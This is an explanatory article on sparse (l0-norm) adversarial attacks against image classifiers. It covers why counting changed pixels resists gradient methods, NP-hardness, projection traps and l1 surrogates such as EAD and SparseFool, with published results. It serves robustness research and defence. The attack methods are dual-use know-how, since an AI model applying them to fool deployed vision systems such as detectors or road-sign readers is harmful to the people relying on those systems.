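# Sparse (l0-norm) adversarial attacks on deep networks: why they are hard to optimise and how differentiable approximations help

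## What a sparse adversarial attack is and how its size is counted

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. Most attacks change every pixel by an amount too small to notice. A sparse adversarial attack changes very few pixels, but may change each of them as far as the image format allows. The attacker adds a vector δ, called the perturbation, to the input. The positions where δ is nonzero form its support.

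Sparse attacks are studied partly for practical reasons. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) mention broken pixels in an LED screen that fool an object detector and stickers on a road sign that mislead a self-driving car. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) add the example of dirt on a windshield. These analogies are loose. A sticker, for example, covers neighbouring pixels, which makes it closer to a patch attack. *FocusBranch* (2026) treats patch attacks separately because the changed pixels must be close together as well as few. Sparse attacks are also useful for diagnosis, which depends less on physical examples. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) point out that a minimal set of changed inputs shows which features a model's decision is most sensitive to.

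### Logits, losses and access

A network computes one real number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Two quantities measure how close the network is to an error. The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, and it is negative when the network misclassifies the input. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class.

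Suppose the logits for cat, dog and truck are 4, 3 and 1, and the image shows a cat. The margin is 1, the probability of "cat" is about 0.71 and the cross-entropy is about 0.35. If a perturbation moves the logits to 3, 3.5 and 1, the margin falls to −0.5, the cross-entropy rises to about 1.02, and the predicted label changes to "dog". An attacker can therefore try to lower the margin or raise the cross-entropy. Backpropagation computes the gradient for either, as it does in training, but the attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels.

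The choice between a margin computed on logits and cross-entropy matters in practice. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven objectives on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Their attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker picks the wrong label in advance (an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label). Both objectives always succeeded, but the average perturbation had Euclidean length 3.47 with the margin and 4.35 with cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner attribute the difference to the softmax output, which is almost flat around a clean image and steep near the decision boundary. They measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the clean image and about one half at the adversarial one, so no single weighting of loss against perturbation size suits the whole search.

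All of this assumes white-box access, in which the attacker knows the architecture and weights and can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, either the label alone or the scores for all classes. Researchers usually assume white-box access when they want to find a model's worst case. Black-box methods are also relevant here because a search without gradients does not need a differentiable measure of size.

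### Four measures of one perturbation

Attackers and defenders need a number for how large δ is, and four are in common use. The l0 norm counts the non-zero entries of δ. The l1 norm adds up their absolute values, the l2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, and the linf norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. Take a perturbation of six entries, δ = (0.6, 0, −0.3, 0, 0.2, 0), and compare it with one that adds 0.01 to each of 3,072 values:

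| Perturbation | l0 | l1 | l2 | linf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, −0.3, 0, 0.2, 0) | 3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 in all 3,072 entries | 3,072 | 30.72 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

The two perturbations have about the same l2 norm, but the second has an linf norm sixty times smaller and an l0 norm about a thousand times larger. A model that withstands perturbations like the second may not have been trained on any like the first.

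Strictly, l0 is not a norm, because doubling a vector must double its norm, but doubling δ leaves the count unchanged. *FocusBranch* therefore calls it a "pseudonorm". The count is also neither convex nor differentiable, so ordinary gradient methods cannot reduce it directly. A change with a small count can still be visible. Croce and Hein show altered pixels that stand out from their surroundings, and they propose extra limits on colour change for attackers who want to stay unnoticed.

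### The two problems

Write x for an input with d values, y for its true label and f for the classifier. A minimum-norm attack tries to solve

minimise ‖δ‖₀ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

This is the form that Cinà and colleagues adopt. A fixed-budget attack sets the number of changes k beforehand and looks for the worst perturbation within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d,

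where L is a loss such as the cross-entropy. Zhong and Liu work with this second form.

The last condition in both is the box constraint, which keeps each scaled pixel intensity between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). A perturbed input outside that range is not an image. The box matters more for sparse attacks than for others because it is the only limit on how much a chosen pixel may change. The simplest way to enforce it is to clip every value back into the range after each step. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searched over w, which can take any value while the pixel stays in the box. Since image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, Carlini and Wagner also rounded the final result and repaired any damage to the attack by adjusting one pixel at a time.

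An exact solution to the minimum-norm problem would also solve the fixed-budget problem for every k, because an input can be misclassified with at most k changes exactly when its smallest adversarial perturbation has k or fewer. Real attacks find approximate solutions, and the two families differ in practice. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives a success rate at every budget, whereas Cinà and colleagues had to rerun each fixed-budget attack for 24, 50 and 100 changes. But a minimum-norm attack also uses computation to shrink perturbations that already fit the budget, so for those comparisons they stopped their own minimum-norm attack as soon as the perturbation fit within k changes.

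### Features and pixels

A colour image stores three values, or features, per pixel, for red, green and blue. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 features. Feature sparsity counts every changed value separately, while pixel sparsity counts a pixel once, however many of its three values change. If the six entries in the example above represent two colour pixels, the example's l0 norm is 3 when counting features and 2 when counting pixels.

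So "20 changes" is ambiguous. In a colour image, changing 20 pixels can change up to 60 features, while 20 changed features can be spread over 7 to 20 pixels. An attack limited to 20 pixels has more freedom than one limited to 20 features, because any 20 features lie in at most 20 pixels. The two counts are the same for grey images such as those in MNIST.

Carlini and Wagner counted pixels because they did not consider an attacker who can alter one colour plane but not the others a meaningful threat. They relaxed this rule only for a fair comparison with an attack that counted features. Croce and Hein also count pixels, as do Zhong and Liu. *USAD* (2026), a study of how to detect adversarial inputs, does the same, running Sparse-PGD with budgets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels. Cinà and colleagues let every attack in their comparison alter the 3,072 values independently. A budget of 24 in their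 results could therefore mean as few as 8 pixels, so readers can't compare it with a 24-pixel result from another paper without rerunning the attack.

### Projected gradient descent, and what it is used for

The standard white-box attack for a fixed budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random perturbation inside the allowed set, then repeatedly takes a step in the direction that raises the loss fastest and projects the result to the nearest point of the allowed set. Each update is δ ← Π(δ + α·s(∇L)), where α is the step size, s turns the gradient into a step direction and Π is the projection. Under an linf budget both parts are trivial, since s keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and Π clips each entry of δ to the permitted range. PGD is a heuristic, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes, and is not guaranteed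 to find the highest loss. Croce and Hein adapted it to l0 with a projection that keeps the k pixels whose changes count most in squared distance and restores the rest to their original colours.

Adversarial training uses such an attack as a defence. For each batch of training images, the developer runs the attack and then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. Training thus becomes a minimisation over weights with a maximisation over perturbations inside it. Because the attack runs at every update, it has to be fast as well as strong.

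A model can also resist gradient attacks because of gradient masking, where its gradients vanish or are misleading even though adversarial inputs exist. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives defensive distillation as an example. This defence divides a network's logits by a large constant, such as 100, during training and removes the division when the network is used. The network learns to produce logits about a hundred times larger than usual, so the softmax saturates and the gradient becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero. The defence cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that a standard attack could still work if it scaled the logits back down and made two other minor changes. The modified attack fooled the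 defended network on 96.4% of images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average.

### Scoring an attack

The attack success rate at k is the share of test inputs that the model misclassifies with at most k changes. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after the attack, so a lower value means a stronger attack. The two add up to 100% when they cover the same inputs and the same budget. The median l0 is the number of changes that is enough to make the model misclassify half of the test inputs. If an attack fails on more than half of them, Cinà and colleagues record the median as infinite. All these figures depend on the attack as well as the model, so they give only an upper bound on the model's robustness, which a better attack could lower.

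Success rates usually include inputs that the model misclassifies even before the attack. In the minimum-norm problem, the solution for such an input is δ = 0, so it counts as a success at every budget. If a model has 90% accuracy and an attack breaks 40% of the correctly classified inputs, the reported rate is 10 + 36 = 46%. Other papers exclude inputs that were already misclassified. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) scores only images that the network originally classified correctly, and would report the same attack at 40%. The discrepancy grows as accuracy falls, so it matters for adversarially trained models, which often lose some accuracy on clean images.

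### The first sparse attacks

The Jacobian saliency map attack, by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, greedily chooses which pixels to change. At each step it computes the derivative of every class output with respect to every input value, then looks for pixels whose increase raises the target output and lowers the sum of the other outputs. Single pixels seldom meet both conditions, so the attack scores them in pairs. A pixel with derivatives of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the rest fails alone, as does one with −0.5 and −6, but together they give 4.5 and −5.9 and pass. The attack sets the chosen pair to its extreme value and repeats. On MNIST it reached the target class in 97.10% of cases and changed an average of 4.02% of the 784 pixels, or about 32.

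Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack reverses the procedure. It starts with every pixel free to change and runs an l2 attack, which has a usable gradient. It then multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient at the adversarial image to estimate how much that pixel contributed to the error. It freezes the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value and runs the l2 attack again from the previous solution, repeating these steps until the attack fails. The procedure cannot shrink the resulting support any further, though a smaller one may exist. Ranking pixels by the size of their change alone gave supports 1.5 times larger.

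For a randomly chosen target class, the shrinking attack needed 16 changes on MNIST, while two versions of the saliency attack needed 45 and 56. On CIFAR-10, the shrinking attack needed 13 changes and the two saliency versions needed 110 and 58. The saliency attack could not run on ImageNet, which has much larger images, because its search over pairs would have taken about 2^36 operations per step. The shrinking attack always succeeded on ImageNet.

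Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the budget to k = 1 and used no gradients. Their method, differential evolution, keeps 400 candidates, each consisting of a pixel's two coordinates and its new colour. In every round it combines existing candidates at random to make 400 new ones, and a new candidate replaces its parent if it moves the network's output probabilities further towards an error. Changing a single pixel caused an error on 22.6% to 35.2% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, depending on the network.

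The paper's better-known figures, 63.5% to 72.9%, come from a noisier version of the data set. Su and colleagues used all of its images, including wrongly classified ones, and treated the network's own prediction as the true label. Their statement that one pixel suffices for "most of the natural images" is based on this easier setting. In a control experiment on the same noisy images, random one-pixel changes, given the same number of trials, fooled two of the three networks on 49.7% and 41.7% of images, but the third on only 15.6%.

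None of these three attacks was among the eleven sparse attacks against which Cinà and colleagues tested their own in 2024.

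## Why counting changed inputs defeats ordinary gradient methods

None of the three early attacks uses gradient descent to reduce the number of changed inputs. That approach fails for five reasons. Two concern the count as a function, two concern the search for a good support, and the last concerns how much a single pixel changes.

### The count has no useful slope

Each entry t of the perturbation adds 0 to the l0 norm if t = 0 and 1 otherwise. This contribution is constant on either side of zero, so its derivative there is 0. At zero the derivative doesn't exist, because the slope between zero and a nearby point h has size 1/|h|, which grows without limit as h approaches zero. An attacker therefore can't use the derivative to decide which way to change t.

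Suppose an attacker adds c‖δ‖₀ to the margin, where δ is the perturbation, and minimises the sum by gradient descent. After one ordinary step on a CIFAR-10 image, nearly all of the 3,072 entries of δ are nonzero. The gradient of the added term is then zero, so the attack reduces only the margin, whatever the weight c. Shrinking an entry from 0.5 to 0.001 leaves the count unchanged. The count falls only when an entry becomes exactly zero, which almost never happens in a gradient step. By contrast, the derivative of the squared l2 norm with respect to each entry is twice that entry, so descent on this norm shrinks every entry a little at each step.

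The predicted label has the same defect as the count, because it stays constant until the input crosses a decision boundary and then jumps. But the attacker can lower the margin instead, which varies continuously. Cinà and colleagues show that the jump then matters little. Their loss also adds 1 while the input is correctly classified, but they set that term's gradient to zero everywhere and report no effect on their results. The count has no underlying continuous quantity of this kind, so the attacker has to construct a substitute.

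### The count is not convex

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The count of changed entries is not convex. For example, the perturbations (1, 0) and (0, 1) each change one entry, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) changes two. In general, if two perturbations each change k entries and have none in common, their average changes 2k.

The set of perturbations that change at most k entries is not convex. A straight line between two allowed perturbations can leave the set, whereas under an linf budget it always stays inside. With two entries and k = 1, the set consists of the two coordinate axes. With d entries, it is a union of flat k-dimensional pieces, one for each choice of k entries, and two pieces meet only where the entries they do not share are zero. An attacker who has used the whole budget therefore can't gradually exchange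 one pixel for another, because the old pixel must return to its original colour before the new one can change at all. Partway through the exchange, the attack is usually weaker than at the start.

Convergence proofs often depend on convexity. *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies attacks that must fool several models at once. Its method alternates a projected gradient step on the perturbation with a step on the weight given to each model. The paper lists the l0 norm among the budgets the method can handle, and the updates do run with it. But the paper's theorem, which guarantees convergence at a rate of 1/T after T steps, assumes that the set of allowed perturbations is convex. The midpoint example shows that the set allowed by an l0 budget is not convex, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

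Sparse attacks are harder to optimise than linf attacks, but the difference is one of degree. The theorem guarantees only a stationary point, where no small step improves the objective to first order, and that point may not be the best attack. An linf attack can also end in a poor local optimum, because a deep network's loss is not convex in the input. A sparse attack has the same non-convex loss and must also search a non-convex set.

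### How many supports there are, and what NP-hardness adds

An attacker who can change 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image can choose them in C(1024, 20) ways, or about 5.5 × 10^41. Testing all these sets at a billion per second would take about 10^25 years. If each colour channel of a pixel counts as a separate feature, there are about 2 × 10^51 ways to choose 20 features. There are about 3 × 10^170 ways to choose 50 pixels from a 224 by 224 ImageNet image. These figures leave out the choice of new colours.

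The problem is hard in a deep network because the effect of changing one pixel depends on which others have changed. A large number of candidates is not enough to make it hard. For a linear classifier, each pixel affects the gap between two logits independently, so an attacker can work out the best change for each of the 1,024 pixels separately, sort the results and take the top 20. Repeating this for every wrong class gives an exact solution in a fraction of a second.

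Papers usually cite *Adaptive Greedy Approximations* (Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda, 1997) for the difficulty. Cinà and colleagues, for example, cite it when they state that finding minimum l0-norm solutions is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for all its instances would yield fast algorithms for every problem in the class NP, which includes many well-known scheduling and packing problems. An algorithm is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some power of the input's size. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

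The theorem is about sparse approximation and doesn't involve a classifier. Given a target vector and a dictionary of unit vectors, the task is to combine at most M of the dictionary vectors, with any weights, to get as close as possible to the target. Natarajan had already proved a companion result in 1995 for using as few vectors as possible while keeping the error below a set tolerance. According to *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, both proofs start from exact cover by 3-sets, the problem of deciding whether some sets in a collection of three-element sets cover every element exactly once.

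For example, the sets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, drawn from the elements 1 to 6, can each be written as a vector with equal entries at its three elements and zeros elsewhere. If the target is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), two of these vectors can reproduce it only if they do not overlap, because they have six nonzero entries between them. The best approximation with M = 2 therefore has zero error exactly when two of the sets form an exact cover, as {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} do here. Anyone who could always find the best approximation could also solve exact cover.

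A sparse attack also looks for few nonzero entries, but it must change a network's decision rather than get close to a target, and it has a box constraint. The 1997 theorem therefore does not directly apply, but a short construction extends the result to networks in general. The input has one entry for each three-element set in an exact cover problem, and all entries start at zero. For each element, the network adds up the entries of the sets that contain it and measures how far the sum is from 1. A layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, can compute these distances. Their total is the true class's logit, and the only other logit is fixed at 1/2. An uncovered element adds 1 to the total, so the network errs only if the sets whose entries changed cover every element. With 3n elements and n changes, those sets must form an exact cover. An algorithm that found the smallest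 sparse attack on every ReLU network would therefore also solve exact cover.

This is a statement about the worst case over all networks, so it does not show that classifiers trained on photographs are among the hard cases. Sparse approximation also has easy cases. *Variable Selection is Hard* (2014) notes that some algorithms perform well when the matrix of available vectors, called the dictionary, meets certain conditions. Lecture slides from the Institute for Advanced Study state explicitly that the hardness proofs need an arbitrary dictionary.

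The problem's hardness also depends on letting the budget grow with the input. An attacker who can change only one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image has just 1,024 positions to try. A black-box attack by Croce and Hein begins by setting each pixel in turn to each of the eight extreme colours, which takes 8,192 images. The same test would need about 33.5 million images for pairs of pixels and about 91 billion for triples.

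The proofs by Davis and colleagues and by Natarajan also concern more precise solutions than an attacker needs. *Variable Selection is Hard* points out that they apply only when the algorithm may not relax both the sparsity and the accuracy of its answer. Other researchers have proved hardness for some relaxed versions of sparse regression, but an attacker who finds a 15-pixel perturbation where 12 pixels would do has still broken the model. The hardness results justify using approximate attacks, but they don't establish whether a particular attack comes close to the true minimum.

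### Projection is easy, but gradient steps get trapped

Given a vector a, the nearest vector with at most k nonzero entries is simple to find. It keeps the k entries of a with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero, because setting entry i to zero adds a_i² to the squared distance.

The box adds a small complication, which Wang and colleagues resolve in closed form. They clip each a_i to its permitted range, which gives δ′_i, and compute

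η_i² = a_i² − (a_i − δ′_i)².

The quantity η_i is the squared distance saved by keeping the clipped entry instead of setting it to zero. The projection keeps the k entries with the largest η_i. The pixel-wise projection of Croce and Hein sums these savings over a pixel's three channels. Under an l1 or l2 budget, the projection onto the same box takes more computation, because Wang and colleagues' formulas contain an unknown that the attacker has to find by bisection.

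The projection finds the nearest allowed point without using the loss, so its result is not always the one an attacker would want. Let a = (0.8, 0.35) and k = 1, and suppose that the first value is already so bright that it can rise by only 0.1. Keeping the first entry reduces the squared distance to a by 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15, while keeping the second reduces it by 0.35² ≈ 0.12. The projection therefore returns (0.1, 0), dropping a permitted change of 0.35 in favour of one of 0.1.

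A more serious problem appears when the attack alternates gradient steps with this projection, as Croce and Hein's PGD0 does. Suppose that k = 1, the current perturbation is δ = (0.8, 0), the loss rises fastest in the direction (0.1, 1), and the step size is 0.5. The second entry raises the loss ten times as fast as the first. The step gives

(0.8, 0) + 0.5 × (0.1, 1) = (0.85, 0.5),

and the projection keeps the larger entry, which leaves (0.85, 0). If the gradient stays the same, the next step gives (0.9, 0.5) and the projection leaves (0.9, 0). The second entry gains 0.5 every time, and loses it again before the next step. If the loss is linear and both entries can rise to 1, the attack ends with a gain of 0.1 over the clean input, although (0, 1) would give a gain of 1.

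If we ignore the box constraint, an entry j outside the support can enter only if α|g_j| is larger than |δ_i + αg_i| for some entry i inside it, where g is the gradient and α is the step size. Entry j must therefore overtake, in a single step, an entry that may have grown over many steps. In the example, this requires a step size above about 0.89. An attacker can choose a step size that large, but then relies on the gradient over nearly the whole range of the pixel. Smaller steps are the usual remedy for an unreliable gradient, but they make it even harder for new entries to enter the support.

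The projection can also turn a small change in its input into a large change in its output. With k = 1, it sends (0.51, 0.50) to (0.51, 0) and (0.50, 0.51) to (0, 0.51). The inputs are about 0.014 apart and the outputs about 0.72, roughly fifty times as far, whereas projection onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points. If the two entries are equal, two sparse points are equally near, and the attacker has to choose between them arbitrarily.

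Methods that add pixels one at a time can also get stuck, as projection can. For their black-box attack, Croce and Hein considered repeatedly adding the single pixel with the greatest effect, but rejected this because it needed too much computation and was vulnerable to poor choices in the early steps. Instead, they sample combinations of pixels that each look promising individually, so no candidate depends on an earlier one.

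### A full pixel change can outrun the gradient

A gradient describes the loss near the current input, but a sparse attack may change a pixel by a large amount, such as from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which studies attacks with a pixel budget, bounds the error in using the gradient to predict the effect of such a change. Let m be the margin and x′ the current input, which may already have some changed pixels. Suppose the attacker adds a change v to one more pixel i, which has C channels. If g_i is the part of the gradient of m at x′ that belongs to pixel i, the first-order prediction of the change in margin is the inner product ⟨g_i, v⟩.

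The derivation follows the pixel along a straight line from its old colour to its new one. At a fraction t of the way, let g_i(t) be the pixel's gradient, so that g_i(0) = g_i. The true change in margin is the sum of the slopes along the line:

Δm = ∫₀¹ ⟨g_i(t), v⟩ dt.

Subtracting the prediction gives

Δm − ⟨g_i, v⟩ = ∫₀¹ ⟨g_i(t) − g_i, v⟩ dt.

Now assume that the pixel's gradient changes by at most λ_i per unit of distance. At fraction t the pixel has moved a distance t‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the l2 norm of v, so the gradient has changed by at most λ_i t‖v‖. The integrand is then at most λ_i t‖v‖², and integrating t from 0 to 1 contributes a factor of 1/2. Since each of the C values moves by at most 1, ‖v‖² is at most C. This gives

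|Δm − ⟨g_i, v⟩| ≤ λ_i‖v‖²/2 ≤ λ_i C/2.

For a colour pixel, the error bound is 1.5λ_i. If an linf step moves each channel of the same pixel by 0.01, then ‖v‖² is at most 0.0003 and the bound, which is proportional to ‖v‖², falls ten thousandfold to 0.00015λ_i. The predicted effect is proportional to the change itself, so it falls only a hundredfold, and the error bound becomes a hundred times smaller relative to it.

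For example, suppose a grey pixel has C = 1 and brightening it by v gives a margin of m(v) = 1 − v + 1.5v², so that λ = 3. For v = 0.01, the gradient predicts a drop of 0.01, and the true drop is 0.00985. For v = 1, it predicts a drop of 1, which would bring the margin to zero, the decision boundary, but the margin rises by 0.5. The error is 1.5, exactly the bound. Even the best value, v = 1/3, lowers the margin by only about 0.17.

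This comparison considers only one pixel, but a real linf step changes all of them. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.01 gives a squared length of about 0.31, so errors can add up across the image. However, the attacker can halve the step, which halves the predicted gain and quarters the error bound, and then compute a new gradient. A sparse attacker can also brighten a chosen pixel in small steps. But small steps don't solve the problem of choosing the pixel, because the attacker has to compare pixels using gradients computed before any of them has changed.

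The same bound also determines when the gradient is reliable. Let Φ_i be the largest drop in margin that the gradient predicts for pixel i within the box. The attacker achieves this predicted drop by moving each channel to the end of its range where the predicted margin is lowest. If the channels have values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and slopes −1, 0.5 and −2, the best moves are +0.8, −0.5 and +0.1, and Φ_i = 0.8 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 1.25. The channel with the steepest slope contributes least because it can move only 0.1. These moves are certain to lower the margin if Φ_i is larger than λ_i C/2, which here, with C = 3, means λ_i below about 0.83. Ranking two pixels with certainty is harder, because their scores must differ by more than the sum of their error bounds.

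*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* acknowledges that the bound has limits. It describes the worst case, and the paper does not estimate λ_i for any model. The gradient of a ReLU network can also jump where a unit switches on or off, so the smoothness assumption holds only piecewise. The argument explains why predictions can fail but not how often. The paper relies on measurements for that, and in them the predicted size of a pixel's effect was a poor guide on every model tested.

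Large pixel changes also undermine methods that take a dense gradient step and then make it sparse. If all 3,072 values contribute equally to a predicted drop in the margin, keeping only 24 of them preserves less than 1% of the drop. To make up the difference, the attack must change those 24 values much more than the original step did, and the original gradient becomes less reliable as the changes grow.

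Researchers have found four ways to work around these obstacles. Some replace the count with the l1 norm or with a smooth function that has a useful slope. Others use adaptive thresholding, setting small entries to zero but adjusting the cut-off as the attack proceeds. Cinà and colleagues combine this with a smooth count. Zhong and Liu relax a mask, giving each pixel a continuous score that can build up over several steps before the pixel enters the support. Random-search attacks try changes to the support and keep only those that improve the true loss.

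## Using the l1 norm in place of the count

The l1 norm measures the total size of the changes instead of their number. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a popular convex surrogate for the count. Unlike the count, it has a slope. Shrinking an entry by 0.1 lowers the l1 norm by 0.1, whether the entry goes from 0.5 to 0.4 or from 0.1 to zero. The squared l2 norm falls by 0.09 in the first case but only 0.01 in the second, so the same reduction lowers it less as an entry approaches zero.

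### The closest convex function to the count

The convex envelope of a function is the largest convex function that never exceeds it. If every entry of the perturbation δ lies between −1 and 1, the convex envelope of the count is the l1 norm. To see why, suppose we round each entry δ_i at random, to 1 or −1 (keeping its sign) with probability |δ_i| and to 0 otherwise. The average of the rounded vectors is δ, and their average count is ‖δ‖₁. The value of a convex function at an average is at most the average of its values, so any convex function that never exceeds the count is at most ‖δ‖₁ at δ. The l1 norm is itself convex and never exceeds the count for these perturbations, so it is the convex envelope.

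This argument assumes that every entry can move by a full unit in either direction, but in an image, a pixel value of 0.8 can rise by only 0.2. Repeating the argument with the actual limits gives a weighted norm, which divides each change by the largest change possible in that direction. Attackers normally use the unweighted norm, which can give a different solution.

Suppose a linear model has weights (3, 2), its first input can rise by at most 0.2 and its second by at most 1, and causing an error requires raising the score by 1.5. Minimising the l1 norm uses the first input as much as possible, because it adds more score per unit of change. Raising it by the full 0.2 adds 0.6, so the second input must rise by 0.45 to add the remaining 0.9. The l1 optimum is therefore (0.2, 0.45), which changes both inputs and has an l1 norm of 0.65. The l0 optimum is (0, 0.75), which changes only one input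 but has a larger l1 norm of 0.75.

The box causes this disagreement. Without it, the l1 optimum would be (0.5, 0), which also changes one input. The weighted norm multiplies the change to the first input by 5 and the change to the second by 1, so its optimum is (0, 0.75). For a linear model with two classes, the weighted norm always has an optimum that changes the fewest possible inputs, because it ranks inputs by model weight times room, which is the most each can contribute. This is not guaranteed for a deep network, because the effective weights change as the input moves.

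### Soft-thresholding and EAD

An attack with an l1 penalty can alternate two steps. It takes a gradient step on everything except the penalty, which gives each entry a provisional value z. It then replaces z with the t that minimises

(t − z)²/2 + β|t|,

where β is the weight of the penalty. For positive t the derivative is t − z + β, which is zero at t = z − β. That solution is positive only if z is larger than β. Negative values behave the same way, so the rule moves every entry towards zero by β and stops it there if it arrives. This is soft-thresholding. With β = 0.05 it turns (0.6, −0.3, 0.02) into (0.55, −0.25, 0). A penalty of βt²/2 would instead divide each entry by 1.05, and no entry would ever reach zero.

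Projection onto an l1 ball also uses soft-thresholding, with the threshold chosen so that the result's l1 norm equals the budget. It avoids the instability of the l0 projection, which sent the nearby points (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51) to different axes. With an l1 budget of 0.51, these points become (0.26, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.26), which are as far apart as before. But both entries stay nonzero, so the result is no sparser than the input.

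EAD, short for elastic-net attack to deep neural networks, applies soft-thresholding to the l2 attack of Carlini and Wagner. It minimises

c·f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

within the image box. The loss f is the largest other logit minus the logit of the attacker's target class, and it stops falling once the target leads by a chosen amount. Setting β to zero recovers the l2 attack. Each iteration runs as follows:

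1. Take a gradient step on c·f plus the squared l2 norm.
2. Soft-threshold each pixel's difference from its original value and clip the result to the box.
3. Add momentum by computing the next gradient slightly beyond the new image, in the direction of the latest move.

The attack runs 1,000 iterations for each of nine values of c, which it picks by binary search. Of all the successful images it finds, it keeps the one with the lowest l1 norm or the lowest elastic-net penalty, which is the weighted sum of the l1 and squared l2 norms. The textbook version of step 2 uses the step size times β as its threshold, but Chen and colleagues use β itself. At their initial step size of 0.01, this makes the effective penalty a hundred times larger than the one in the formula.

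The soft-thresholding step is essential. The l1 penalty has almost no effect when pixels are kept in their valid range by Carlini and Wagner's method, which writes each pixel as a tanh of a free variable. On MNIST, raising the penalty weight β from 0 to 0.01 reduced the average l1 size of the perturbation from 22.63 to 13.56 with EAD, which uses soft-thresholding, but only from 22.46 to 22.27 with the tanh version.

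On CIFAR-10, the l2 attack produced perturbations with an average l1 norm of 13.62, and EAD reduced this to 6.07. Both attacks always reached the target class. However, EAD raised the average l2 norm from 0.39 to 0.61 and the largest single change from 0.044 to 0.17. On ImageNet, it reduced the average l1 norm from 232 to 41. These figures show that EAD concentrates the perturbation, but the comparison doesn't include the number of changed pixels.

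### SparseFool and the linearised boundary

EAD has to search for a weight c that balances the loss against the size of the perturbation. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) avoids this search by solving a series of linear problems much like the two-input example. Each round starts with DeepFool, an earlier l2 attack, which finds a nearby point on the decision boundary. The gradients of the two competing logits at that point define a flat approximation to the boundary. SparseFool then looks for the smallest l1 change that reaches this approximation. It moves the input with the largest weight as far as necessary, or as far as the box allows. If that isn't enough, it moves the input with the next largest weight, and so on. If the network still predicts the original label after these changes, a new round begins from the current image.

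For the linear model with weights (3, 2), this procedure gives (0.2, 0.45), which is the l1 optimum but changes one more input than necessary. A control parameter λ also affects sparsity. At λ = 1 the attack targets the estimated boundary, and larger values move the target further beyond it. With larger values, the attack usually needs fewer rounds but changes more pixels.

*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that, on MNIST, SparseFool's perturbations were 2.9 times sparser than those of the Jacobian saliency map attack and that it ran 4.7 times faster. On CIFAR-10, its perturbations were less sparse than those of the one-pixel attack. On ImageNet, it changed 0.21% of the pixels on average, or about 105 in a 224 by 224 image, and took 7 seconds per image. Changing the same number of randomly chosen values fooled the networks far less often, so the choice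 of pixels mattered.

### Why an l1 attack has to take the box into account

An attacker can also fix an l1 budget ε and run PGD inside it. Without the box constraint, the steepest step puts the entire budget on the one input with the largest gradient. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found this version of PGD "highly inefficient". At each step, their attack, SLIDE, changes a fixed share of the inputs (1% by default), choosing those with the largest gradients.

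Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, show that the steepest step is less sparse when it accounts for the box constraint, which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Because no value can move past its limit, the step moves inputs to their limits in order of gradient size, largest first, until the total change reaches the budget ε. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average distance to the limit is one half, which suggests about 2ε changed inputs. Croce and Hein calculate an expected number slightly above that. For their usual CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 12, the steepest step therefore changes at least 24 inputs on average, compared with one when the box is ignored.

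The box also affects the projection. Earlier l1 attacks projected onto the l1 ball, then clipped the result to the box. In the linear model with a budget of 1, a gradient step might produce the perturbation (1.2, 0.9). Projection onto the l1 ball subtracts 0.55 from each entry, giving (0.65, 0.35). Clipping reduces the first entry to 0.2, giving (0.2, 0.35). This perturbation uses only 0.55 of the budget and changes the score by 1.3, less than the 1.5 needed for an error.

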